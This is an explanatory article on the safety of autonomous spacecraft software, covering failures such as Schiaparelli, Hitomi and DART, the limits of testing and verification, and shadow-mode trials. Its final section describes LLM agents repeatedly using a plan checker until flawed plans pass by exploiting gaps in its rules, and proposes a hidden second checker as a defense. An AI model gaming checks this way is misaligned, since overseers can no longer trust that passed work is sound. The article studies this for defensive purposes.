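DeepSpace-2 has almost certainly not launched yet. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* gives the launch date as the fourth quarter of 2026, but the spacecraft was due to share a rocket with IM-3, a lunar lander built by Intuitive Machines. In October, Foust (2026) reported in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that this launch had been delayed until 2027, and NASA now lists it for early that year (Jspace News, *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3*, 2026). If AstroForge still wants to fly Autonomy-1 in 2027, it will have less time to learn from the shadow test.

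| Mission | Plan | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Odin | Find out whether an asteroid is metallic | Launched in February 2025 and lost contact |
| DeepSpace-2 | Travel to an asteroid with Solo in shadow mode | Launch delayed to 2027 |
| Autonomy-1 | Complete a mission without ground commands | Planned for 2027 |

The only one of these spacecraft that has flown did not carry Solo and failed early. In *Odin't*, AstroForge's account of the loss, Snowden reports that the company built Odin in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30 percent chance of success. Much of the trouble was with the ground stations. One had the wrong polarization, another pointed at the wrong coordinates, a third lost an amplifier the day before launch, and a recently built cell tower interfered with a fourth. An amateur with a 22-meter dish in Germany picked up Odin's first signal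 seven hours after launch. A second signal followed at 15 hours, but the team never established steady contact.

A spacecraft that needed no commands would not depend on ground stations in this way, which is a good argument for AstroForge's plan. But some of Odin's known weaknesses had much simpler remedies. For example, its radio amplifier was not set to turn on by default. The company's list of lessons includes an automatic beacon, better testing, backup ground stations and simpler early missions, none of which requires a neural network. Odin also returned very little data, so AstroForge will probably have to train Solo largely on simulations.

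### Why repair is harder than detection

Odin also shows why noticing a fault is much easier than fixing it. AstroForge knew that the spacecraft had gone quiet but never established why. Its leading theory is that the solar panels did not fully open. Another is that the spacecraft was tumbling, so its antenna only occasionally pointed at Earth.

The two possible faults would need different repairs. If a panel was stuck, Odin needed to save power and keep trying to open it. If Odin was tumbling, it needed to steady itself, which takes power. Without the panels, the battery would have lasted only about two and a half hours, so attempting the wrong repair could have used up the energy needed for the right one.

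A false alarm from a fault detector wastes an engineer's time, but a repair program that acts on it changes a healthy spacecraft. If there were 100 false alarms a day, a program that responded to every alarm would make 100 needless repairs. It might switch from a good unit to a worn backup, or close a valve that will not open again. It might also restart a computer, which can erase the record of what went wrong.

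Whether an onboard repair is worth the risk depends largely on how long the spacecraft can wait. Suppose it can go into safe mode with a 1 percent chance of being lost before engineers fix the fault. The onboard program would choose the right repair 80 percent of the time, and one wrong repair in ten would destroy the spacecraft. Acting at once then carries a risk of

0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent,

twice the risk of waiting, even though the program is usually right. But if a leak will destroy the spacecraft within an hour and a reply from Earth takes two, waiting means certain loss. The same program would then be well worth using, even if every wrong repair were fatal.

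De Curtò and colleagues propose a score for how much autonomy a mission needs, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = log₁₀(delay in seconds + 1) ÷ 5.

A Mars landing with a round-trip delay of 840 seconds scores 0.585, and a buoy on Titan with a delay of 9,521 seconds scores 0.796. The formula leaves out how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. A buoy that is cooling slowly can wait more than two and a half hours for a reply, but a lander in mid-descent can't, so the lander needs more autonomy despite its lower score.

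When there is time, people still do much of the difficult diagnosis. In November 2026, Caltech announced that its ASTRA robot had assembled a section of an antenna frame in orbit. Engineers on Earth had to work out why the assembly had run into trouble and send up a workaround, according to *Caltech's ASTRA robot built a truss bay in orbit. What's next?* (Popular AI, 2026). The robot could wait while they studied the problem.

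A more cautious design would let a learned model choose only from a short list of repairs that engineers have approved and that the spacecraft can undo. The list would include switching off an instrument but not venting a fuel tank. Engineers would still have to consider what each repair disables. For instance, the spacecraft can easily turn its radio receiver back on, but if the software that should do this is faulty, the spacecraft can't receive a command from Earth to do it.

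## Why have automated spacecraft been lost?

Several automated spacecraft have crashed or broken apart because their software acted alone on wrong information about the situation. The software was conventional automation, which follows rules and formulas that people wrote, and none of the inquiries blamed machine learning. Only the lunar lander Athena may have carried a learned component, since its operator uses machine learning to track craters. The losses still matter for AI because a learned system would depend on the same kinds of sensors and would often be just as far from human help.

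### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

ESA built the Schiaparelli lander to practice for a later mission, but it crashed on Mars in October 2016. Its software tracked the lander's tilt by adding up readings from a rotation sensor, and a radar measured the distance to the ground. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the findings of the inquiry into the crash.

When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung back and forth faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. As long as the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily in one direction at the maximum rate. The engineers believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second (a round figure for illustration), that would have caused an error of

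150 × 0.015 ≈ 2 degrees.

The flag lasted much longer, and the error grew to about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging almost upside down. The radar came on just under a minute later and measured the distance correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the tilt. For a lander 3.7 kilometers up, the result is

3.7 × cos 165° ≈ −3.6 kilometers,

which is below the ground. The software did detect that the radar disagreed with its other estimates. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it, and combined the correct distance with the wrong tilt.

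The software then released the parachute. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The software was set to switch them off when the lander's energy, which depends on speed and altitude, fell below a threshold. For each kilogram of the lander, a speed of 100 meters per second (an invented value) adds 5,000 joules, but an altitude of −3.6 kilometers subtracts about 13,400. The total was far below the threshold, so the thrusters stopped, and Schiaparelli fell 3.7 kilometers and hit the ground at about 540 kilometers per hour.

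The software had worked as specified. But when the sensor was delivered, nobody recorded how long the flag lasted, and nobody tested it afterward. The project's simulations also left out how a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed. When JPL ran a more detailed simulation after the crash, the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in many trials.

The inquiry concluded that a 15-millisecond flag would probably have led to a successful landing. Its members also believed that the software could have recovered from the error by using the radar to work out the lander's tilt. Checking for a negative altitude would have exposed the problem, and so would checking for radar echoes from the ground, since a lander facing the sky would not have received any.

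### A crater rim and a discarded measurement

Schiaparelli's software made a wrong calculation from a correct distance. In April 2023, the software on the first Hakuto-R lander, from the Japanese company ispace, rejected correct measurements. ispace (2023) explains that the ground below the lander dropped by about 3 kilometers when it crossed the rim of a crater on its way to the landing site. The measured altitude correctly jumped, but by more than the software allowed for, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

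The lander slowed to less than 1 meter per second, just as planned, and its software calculated that it had reached the surface. It was actually about 5 kilometers up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. Under the Moon's gravity of 1.62 meters per second squared, a fall from 5 kilometers ends at

√(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 meters per second.

The engineers had included the rule to protect the lander from a broken sensor. They had also run many landing simulations, but ispace changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and the simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

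### Hitomi and the spin that didn't exist

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, broke apart in Earth orbit on March 26, 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by Japan's space agency, JAXA, traces the loss to a small error in measuring the telescope's rotation.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, whose readings are always slightly off. The software estimated this error by comparing the gyroscopes with a star tracker, and then corrected for it. After each turn to a new target, the estimate briefly became much too large, until data from the star tracker brought it back down. On March 26 the star tracker lost its lock on the stars while the estimate was still too large, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. Hitomi was pointing steadily, but its software calculated that it was turning. The software used the reaction wheels to counter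 this apparent rotation, which made the satellite start to rotate.

The star tracker recovered after about four minutes. By then it was too late, because the software rejected any star tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the difference reached that limit in

60 ÷ 21.7 ≈ 2.8 minutes.

A Sun sensor could have revealed the error. The designers had decided not to use it to trigger safe mode because its field of view was too narrow for some normal observing angles, which would have caused false alarms and interrupted observations. They relied on operators to notice if the software stopped using the star tracker, but didn't explain the procedure well enough. Telemetry from three ground contacts over the following hours showed that the satellite was pointing the wrong way, but the rotation continued.

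After about six hours, the reaction wheels neared their limit and Hitomi switched to a safe mode, which should have saved it by using thrusters to stop its rotation. But four weeks earlier, an operator at a support company had entered new thruster settings with negative numbers where the software needed positive ones. The operator was doing this task for the first time, with a tool that had no manual. JAXA approved the upload without noticing that nobody had checked the settings in the simulator. The thrusters therefore sped up the rotation. JAXA calculates that the solar panels would break off at a rotation speed of about 150 degrees per second.

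### DART's collision with its target

In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with a satellite it was supposed to approach without help from the ground. Both spacecraft survived, but the mission failed. NASA later reused the name DART for the spacecraft it deliberately crashed into an asteroid.

NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a loop in the navigation software. Whenever the estimated position differed too much from the measurements, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the GPS receiver. But the receiver's speed reading was off by about 0.6 meters per second. Over three minutes, an uncorrected error of that size adds up to

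0.6 × 180 = 108 meters.

DART's software restarted about once every three minutes throughout the mission, and the spacecraft wasted fuel correcting path errors that did not exist. The requirements said that the software should tolerate a speed measurement error of 2 meters per second, more than three times the actual error. A late change had also made the software rely more on its own estimates and less on measurements. Because of schedule pressure, nobody tested this change properly, and the inquiry found that the original setting would have stopped the repeated restarts. The simulations before launch could not reveal the problem because the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly.

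DART also carried a laser-based sensor that could measure the distance to the satellite directly. The software would start these measurements only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 meters. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 meters, so although it could steer toward the satellite, it couldn't tell how far away the satellite was.

DART's collision-avoidance program used the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of impact, the software calculated that the satellite was 130 meters away and that DART was backing off at 0.3 meters per second. In fact, DART was moving toward the satellite at 1.5 meters per second. Controllers had noticed the navigation trouble earlier but could do nothing, because DART had no way to receive commands. Its designers had considered this appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy.

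### Three lunar landings in 2025

Three companies' landers reached the Moon in 2025, and two of them had trouble measuring their altitude. The third, Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost, landed upright within its 100-meter target, according to Physics World's *Firefly Aerospace’s Blue Ghost mission achieves perfect lunar landing*, and completed 14 days of work on the surface.

Four days later, Athena, from the US company Intuitive Machines, hit the ground at 10 to 13 meters per second and tipped over, when its software had calculated that it was still about 400 meters up. Aerospace America (2025) reports that the laser rangefinder was picking up noise even when the laser wasn't firing, and that the team knew this before the descent. Engineers spent three orbits trying to fix it. The lander could have stayed in orbit for up to 11 more days, but the Moon's rotation would have carried the landing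 site beyond the area covered by its crater maps. The team decided to land, hoping the noise would change on the way down.

The company also blamed the long shadows near the Moon's south pole, according to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown during IM-2* (2025). It had based the crater maps on images taken from 100 kilometers up, and the craters looked different from lower altitudes. The next lander will carry a second rangefinder from a different supplier.

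In June, ispace lost its second lander, Resilience. Its laser rangefinder began to give valid readings only about a kilometer above the surface, according to Moon Monday. The last telemetry showed the lander 193 meters up and moving at 42 meters per second, as Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports. If all of that speed was downward, stopping in time would have required a deceleration of

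42² ÷ (2 × 193) ≈ 4.6 meters per second squared,

nearly three times the Moon's gravity. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and the engines. It concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. This was a different model from the one on the first lander, because the supplier had stopped making the old one.

All three landers controlled their own descent, so Blue Ghost's landing shows that conventional automation can land safely on the Moon. But Blue Ghost landed on a lava plain, which is much easier terrain than Athena's polar site, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its success was due to better equipment.

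### When people sent the wrong command

People on Earth have also lost healthy spacecraft. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for more than six years when controllers sent it new battery-charging software in November 1982. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact. In 1988, controllers of the Soviet probe Phobos 1 sent a command sequence with a single wrong character. The faulty sequence switched off the system that kept the probe's solar panels facing the Sun, and the batteries ran down.

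NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs on the ground used different units. One gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigation team's software treated the values as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The orbiter reached Mars at an altitude of about 57 kilometers instead of the planned 226, too deep in the atmosphere to survive.

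In all three cases the spacecraft carried out its instructions. A mistake on the ground can therefore be as fatal as one on board, even though people on the ground usually have more time to catch it.

### Would a learned system have done better?

The failures of the automated spacecraft had four main causes, and most of the spacecraft had several of them.

| Spacecraft | Wrong sensor data | Wrong assumption | Untested condition | Missing plausibility check |
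|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | Rotation sensor at its limit | The estimated tilt is correct | Violent swinging under the parachute | Altitude can't be negative |
| Hakuto-R, first lander | None | A large jump means a broken sensor | Crater rim on the new route | A check existed but rejected good data |
| Hitomi | Star tracker dropped out briefly | The software's estimate is better than the star tracker | New thruster settings | Comparison with the Sun sensor |
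| DART | GPS speed off by 0.6 m/s | The receiver measures speed perfectly | Late change to the software | Independent check of distance |
| Athena | Noisy rangefinder | The noise may change during descent | Craters in low polar light | Second type of altimeter |
| Resilience | Valid readings came too late | The rangefinder performs as expected | Not established | Not established |

A learned system might have handled the wrong sensor data better when data from other sensors could have revealed the error. For example, a network that combined all of Schiaparelli's measurements could have learned that a lander receiving strong radar echoes can't be upside down, though a simple handwritten rule could also have caught this.

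Athena and Resilience are harder cases because they lacked reliable altitude readings for much of the descent. A neural network might have estimated altitude from the apparent size of craters in camera images. But the lighting was already making it hard for Athena's system to recognize craters, and Ingenuity crashed on Mars after its camera images showed too few surface features to track. None of these inquiries compared a learned system with a conventional one on the same descent, so they can't show which would have done better.

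The wrong assumptions would probably have affected a learned system just as badly, because engineers would have trained it in the same simulators. A network trained for Schiaparelli would have practiced with a parachute that swung too gently, and one trained for DART would have learned that the GPS speed was always right. Engineers would also have had more trouble finding the mistake afterward, because a neural network has no single rule that they can find and rewrite. ispace, by contrast, could identify the rule that rejected the altitude readings and change it. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that, according to the company, these fixes worked on Resilience.

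A learned system might well have done worse in untested conditions. The network that Stanford tested on the space station often drew paths through unfamiliar obstacles, and a network that had never seen a 3-kilometer drop could have reacted to it unpredictably. Training on thousands of varied landscapes would have helped if they included tall crater rims. But testing the conventional software on the same landscapes would probably have revealed its flaw.

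Plausibility checks are useful whether a person wrote the controller or a network learned it, but they are harder to design than the rule about negative altitude makes them seem. The rule that led to the loss of the first Hakuto-R lander was a plausibility check, and so was Hitomi's 1-degree limit. Both compared a sensor reading with the software's own estimate and treated the estimate as correct. After DART, NASA's investigators recommended that collision avoidance use sensors completely independent of the main navigation system. A third measurement also helps, because two conflicting measurements aren't enough to identify the wrong one.

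The spacecraft also needs a safe response when a check fails. Schiaparelli's software detected a disagreement, but it had not been programmed with another way to land. A neural network might have found one, but it might also have departed from the planned procedure during a normal descent and caused a crash.

AI might have been more useful on the ground, where a language model could have checked the signs in Hitomi's thruster settings or the units in the Mars Climate Orbiter files. Whether it would have caught the errors is unknown, and Hitomi's team had a simulator for checking the settings but did not use it.

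### Why the losses don't show who is safer

Many spacecraft losses can't be blamed clearly on either people or software. Michiura (2018) attributes Hitomi's loss to the way its software combined sensor data, while Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* blames shortcuts and human error. Both are right, since the software started the rotation and a person's mistake made it fatal. Athena's software misjudged the altitude, but people chose to land with a rangefinder they knew was faulty. Scott Croomes, who led the DART inquiry, said in *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006) that the failure had several causes and that removing any one of them would have prevented it.

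People and software also do different jobs. Software is in control during many of the crashes because it handles the most dangerous minutes of a robotic landing. Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon in all six attempts, but they could see the ground, had computers to help them and flew in a far more expensive program.

The sample is also small. Only one of the four missions flown so far in NASA's commercial lunar lander program was fully successful, according to Foust. If those four were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent. One of the failures was a propellant leak unrelated to navigation. By contrast, all four of China's robotic lunar landings up to early 2025 succeeded, according to Astronomy's *Firefly’s Blue Ghost lander nails lunar mission*. Those landers also had to control their own descent. None of the US and Chinese robotic landers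 planned for 2026 had launched by late October, which has delayed further evidence.

A list of losses also leaves out the disasters that people and software prevented. When fault protection saves a spacecraft or an engineer catches a wrong command before the uplink, usually no public inquiry follows. To compare people with automation fairly, agencies would have to count these near misses as well as the losses, and divide both counts by the number of times people and automation had each done the same job under similar conditions.

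## How can anyone show that such a system is fit to fly?

A new system has no losses or near misses to count, so before launch engineers need other evidence that it will work. Most of that evidence comes from testing, but a long run of successful tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and no trial affects the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high p could still be after a clean record, statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

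(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is an upper limit at 95 percent confidence. The real failure rate may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that.

| Clean record | What counts as a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 35 plans by GPT-5.4 in AstroAgentBench | An invalid plan | About 8% |
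| 384 plans by Perseverance's Onboard Planner | An anomaly that forces a return to the old method | About 0.8% |
| 30,000 trials of any system | Any failure the engineers choose | 1 in 10,000 |

The Onboard Planner took about two years to run its 384 plans, so 30,000 plans would take more than 150 years at that rate. Aircraft engineers work with even stricter targets. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a set of guidelines for European space projects, quotes a typical requirement of less than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would require a single aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without an accident.

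The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. In the Onboard Planner's first year, software flaws twice made the rover lose some activity. If those were the only such losses in all 384 plans, the same method would give an upper limit of about 1.6 percent of plans, twice the figure in the table. When engineers fix a flaw, the repaired program is strictly speaking a new one, with no record of its own.

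Even these limits are too optimistic if failures come in clusters. The 35 benchmark cases came from seven families of five, and cases in the same family share a file format and traps. One agent made the same mistake in all five cases of a family. If each family counts as a single trial, there are only seven trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 35 percent.

A test record also covers only conditions like those in the tests. Perseverance's visual odometry almost always works, but it kept failing on featureless ground. All the Onboard Planner's plans ran on one rover, so they are weak evidence of how the same software would work on a lander on an icy moon.

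### A bug that 300 hours of testing missed

In May 1999, an AI system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. It consisted of a planner that worked out what to do, an executive that turned the plan into commands, and a program that diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how the executive got stuck in flight because of the same kind of error that NASA researchers had found in another part of the executive two years earlier.

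The executive ran many tasks at once. One of them kept checking whether a signal had arrived from another task and, if not, went to sleep until the next signal. If the signal arrived between the check and the moment the task fell asleep, the task missed it. The other task was waiting for a reply, so both waited forever, which programmers call a deadlock.

Testing rarely finds such errors because they depend on exact timing. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and perhaps only a few cause an error. Remote Agent's team found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months of testing, but the deadlock never appeared in more than 300 hours on JPL's most realistic test system.

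By the 3/n rule, after 300 hours without a deadlock, the rate could still be as high as one every 100 hours. If a deadlock was equally likely at any time, the chance of one during the planned two-day experiment could have been as high as 38 percent. A deadlock occurred after about 20 hours. According to SpaceDaily, the first sign of trouble was that Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine as expected.

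The spacecraft was never in danger, because ground controllers or the onboard fault protection could switch Remote Agent off with a single command. Remote Agent had already met 70 percent of its objectives. The team found the error that same day and completed the remaining objectives three days later in a new six-hour run. They also wrote a repair but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

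In 1997, the researchers examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model of the software can reach. A state records how far each task has got and what is in memory. Two tasks with ten steps each have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, so checking every state takes far less work than running all 184,756 possible orders of their steps. If a state breaks a rule, the model checker prints the sequence of events that led to it.

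The researchers condensed about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. They kept the part that stops tasks from interfering with one another, such as when one switches a camera on while another is trying to switch it off. Then they wrote two rules. A task must release everything it has reserved before it ends, and if something a task depends on stops working, that task must stop too. Building the model took 12 person-weeks. Each run of the checker took at most 20 seconds, and the runs led the researchers to five errors, four of them in the timing between tasks. The programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

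One of the five errors followed the same pattern as the deadlock in flight. The 1997 check could not have caught the later error because the programmers had not yet written the code that contained it. The researchers had also set out to evaluate the method rather than approve the whole system.

After the deadlock, the NASA group tested whether it could find the error without being told where it was. It received the source code on a Friday. People narrowed the search to about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognized the pattern from 1997, and by Sunday the group's model checker had found the deadlock. The test is therefore good evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error in the full program.

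Model checking can prove that certain errors are absent, which ordinary testing can't, but the proof applies only to the model and the rules that someone wrote down. For instance, the real software counted signals without limit, which would have given the model infinitely many states. The researchers made the model's counter restart after three signals, but they had no proof that every error in the software would still appear in the model.

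### What mathematics can prove about a neural network

Search-based planners and the monitors used in run-time assurance are ordinary programs, so engineers can apply model checking to them. Neural networks need other methods. A verification program can take a range of inputs to a network and calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If that output range lies within the safe limits, the network is safe for all of those inputs, including those nobody tested.

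A network with only two neurons shows the difficulty. Its input x is a pointing error between −1 and 1 degree. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive, neuron B outputs −x if x is negative, and otherwise each outputs zero. The sum of the two outputs sets how hard to drive a wheel, which can take up to 1.5 units. The sum never exceeds 1, because only one neuron can be active at a time. But a simple verification program calculates a range of 0 to 1 for each neuron separately, then adds the ranges to get 0 to 2, so it can't prove that the network stays within the wheel's limit.

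A more exact program treats each combination of active and inactive neurons as a separate case. Two neurons give four cases, but 100 neurons give

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Good verification programs can rule out most cases without calculating them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

The size of network that engineers can verify depends partly on what they want to prove, so no fixed number of neurons marks the limit. If they only ask whether slight noise in one image could change the answer, most neurons stay either on or off, which leaves few cases to check. Proving something about every possible image is much harder. According to ECSS, verification becomes difficult even for shallow networks with simple layers, and it can take more computing power than training the network did. That assessment dates from 2024, and the tools have probably improved since.

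Controllers add another difficulty because each command changes the next input. The verification program has to carry its calculated range forward through a model of the spacecraft, and the range usually gets wider at each step. If it widens by 10 percent per step (an invented figure), it is about 117 times as wide after 50 steps, and by then it probably includes unsafe outputs that the real network would never produce.

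A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. "Never command more than 1 newton" is easy to write as a formula, but "never miss a boulder" is hard because nobody can define a boulder in terms of pixels.

### Standards written for ordinary code

Engineering standards have the same problem. ECSS (2025) sets out a software process from defining requirements to verification and validation. If a requirement says that the lander must reject any altitude below zero, a reviewer can find the lines of code that do this and a tester can try them. In a neural network, no particular weight implements a particular requirement. Engineers use the network because they couldn't write complete rules, so the labeled examples partly take the place of the requirements.

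Engineers can still write a requirement such as "find 99 percent of the rocks in the test images", but they can verify it only with a statistical test, which has the limits described above. Validation then includes checking whether the test images resemble the ground where the rover will drive, and testing on more images of the same kind wouldn't show this.

NASA also requires projects to measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If tests can't reach some of the code for a good reason, NASA allows a review of that code instead. Coverage is useful for ordinary software because it shows whether tests have missed a branch, such as the one a program follows when altitude is negative. But a typical neural network puts every image through the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture of a rock can give 100 percent coverage without showing how the network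 handles any other picture.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* says that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks and asks projects to show instead that each component of the network affects its output. ECSS describes a related measure, the share of neurons that the tests activate. Both can reveal parts of a network that the tests never exercised, but an active neuron can still contribute to a wrong answer.

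Despite these gaps, NASA says that all of its ordinary software requirements apply to AI. The current requirements took effect in March 2022 and expire in March 2027 (NASA, 2022), so a revision could soon address learned systems more directly. For now, NASA recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority approves a safety case, a document that lists the hazards, the safeguards, the conditions under which the system may operate and the remaining risk. NASA says that "no provable means yet exists" to certify AI for safety-critical roles, but a project may still use AI in such a role if it can justify the choice and its plan for training and testing.

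The ECSS handbook covers most space software. It excludes only the highest category, which includes software that could cause a death and has no backup. A neural network that could lose an uncrewed mission is therefore within its scope. Its recommended process has several steps:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the network will work, such as the range of lighting.
2. They collect data that covers those conditions, including the worst cases.
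3. They set part of the data aside and use it only once, to test the finished network. If they kept adjusting the network until it did well on this data, the result would no longer show how it handles new data.
4. They list the ways in which the network could fail and what each failure would do to the spacecraft.
5. For serious failures, they add a safety cage, which is ECSS's term for run-time assurance.

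The 3/n rule shows why the last step is so attractive. Suppose a network gives no unsafe commands in 300 trials, and a separate monitor catches all of 300 unsafe commands that engineers feed it. Each could still fail up to 1 percent of the time. But if their failures are independent, the chance that the network gives an unsafe command and the monitor misses it is at most about

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

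The engineers have reached this figure with 600 trials instead of 30,000, but with somewhat less confidence, because both limits have to hold. The saving disappears if the network and the monitor tend to fail together, for example because they use the same faulty sensor. A second neural network trained on similar images might make the same mistakes as the first, so ECSS has good reason to advise, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML."

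ECSS treats AI that follows handwritten rules much like ordinary software, because people can read and review the rules. This is why JPL could test the Onboard Planner against 154 written requirements. ECSS would check a rule-based system in the same way as machine learning if its logic were too complicated to describe easily with a decision tree.

The handbook offers guidelines, but projects still largely decide for themselves how to approve a learned system. More formal rules may follow, as ECSS (2025) lists a standard for machine-learning software in its chart of standards. ESA is also working with Airbus and KP Labs on ways to check networks that monitor telemetry, navigate by camera or analyze images of the Earth. Waiting for better rules also has drawbacks. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) warned aviation regulators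 that the lack of accepted evidence makes development too expensive and delays the use of AI in safety-critical systems.

### Simulation, shadow mode and gradual release

Most evidence about a learned system still comes from running it. Engineers can test it in a simulator, run it in shadow mode on real data, or give it control a little at a time.

| Method | What it tests well | What it leaves untested |
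|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many situations, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Shadow mode | Decisions on real data, without risk | What would happen if the spacecraft carried them out |
| Gradual release | Real decisions with real consequences | Rare conditions, critical events and use at full scale |

A simulator can run 30,000 trials quickly, so it is often the only practical way to look for rare failures. But all the trials share the simulator's errors. More runs would not have revealed DART's GPS problem, for example, because the simulator left it out. ECSS says that the best simulators differ very little from a real satellite, but that the difference is hard to measure.

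In shadow mode, the system receives real data, so it must handle real noise and faults. How much this test proves depends on whether the system's decisions would affect the data it receives next. A fault detector that only raises alarms doesn't change the telemetry, so running it in shadow mode is almost a complete test.

For a system that steers, the test leaves out much more. Imagine a driving program that always steers 2 degrees too far to the left. In shadow mode, the old program keeps the rover on its path, so each of the new program's decisions looks almost right. If the new program were in control and nothing corrected it, the rover would be

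100 × sin 2° ≈ 3.5 meters

off its path after 100 meters, perhaps among rocks that never appeared in the test. AstroForge's plan to fly Solo in shadow mode therefore makes sense as a first step, but it can't show what Solo would do after a mistake of its own.

The two programs will also sometimes disagree, and engineers then have to work out which was right. If they count every disagreement as an error by the new system, they may reject it for answers that were better than the old system's.

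ECSS recommends that engineers release post-launch updates to a learned system gradually. The new version handles a small share of cases at first, and engineers increase the share if it does well. This suits a large constellation, though a small trial can miss rare failures. Suppose an operator with 10,000 satellites installs an update on 100 of them and sees no failures in 30 days. That is 3,000 satellite-days, so the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 per satellite-day. Updating the whole constellation could then cause up to ten failures a day.

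A small release can also miss problems that arise only when two updated satellites meet. If 1 percent of the satellites have the update, only about one in 10,000 encounters within the constellation involves two updated satellites. If the update made both satellites dodge the same way, for example, the trial would probably never reveal it.

A mission with only one rover can introduce new software gradually by limiting what it controls, even though it can't try the update on a small part of a fleet first. JPL did this with the Onboard Planner, starting with half an hour of dummy activities. This approach doesn't work for a landing, because a lander can't hand over just a small part of its descent. The closest equivalent is to run the new software in shadow mode while proven software lands the spacecraft, and let the new software take over on a later mission.

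A network can also become unfit to fly after it has been approved. A camera may wear out and produce darker pictures than any in the training data, or a thruster may fail, so that commands no longer have the effect the network learned. ECSS therefore advises teams to monitor a network's inputs and outputs throughout the mission and to keep the old version available. It generally recommends retraining on the ground rather than on the spacecraft, partly because a network that learns while in control might start choosing actions that produce data it handles well, at the expense of the mission.

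### When an agent can learn to pass the test

LLM agents that write mission plans need all of these tests, but they can weaken a test by using it many times. In AstroAgentBench, agents could run the official plan checker any number of times and revise their plans until it reported no errors.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one flawed plan in 100 (an invented figure). If an agent submits a single flawed plan, the risk that it passes is 1 percent. If the agent keeps submitting different flawed plans until one passes, the chance that the checker accepts a bad plan within 100 attempts is

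1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The real risk could be lower, because the agent may find a good plan first. It could also be higher, because agents use the checker's error messages to decide what to change, rather than revising at random, and this can lead them to a gap in its rules. If the checker omits the energy used for heating, for example, plans that heat too much are more likely to pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since any search for a plan that passes will find such gaps if they are easier to reach than a good plan.

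A good defense is to keep a second checker that the agent never sees, and to run it only once, on the final plan. ECSS's rule about using the test data only once has the same purpose. If the second checker also accepts one flawed plan in 100, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, only 1 percent of the flawed plans that get past the first checker will pass the second. If the plan fails, the team should investigate before the agent tries again. Feeding the result back to the agent would let it learn to pass the second checker too.

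Two checkers will make related errors if both come from the same mistaken reading of the mission's rules. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a system for farm robots that tries to avoid this. One language model writes the plan, while another writes a formal description of what the plan should achieve. SPIN, the model checker that NASA used on Remote Agent, then compares the two. The paper reports that even trivial information passed between the models could bias them, so at first they only have to agree on the number of tasks. A third model, from a different company, judges whether examples of acceptable missions match the user's request.

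SPIN can prove that the plan fits the formal description, but the description may not match what the user wanted. If all the models misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, the wrong plan will pass. For a spacecraft, engineers could write permanent rules, such as the minimum battery charge, by hand and use a language model only to describe each day's goals. They would then need to review the rules only once, although someone would still have to check the goals.

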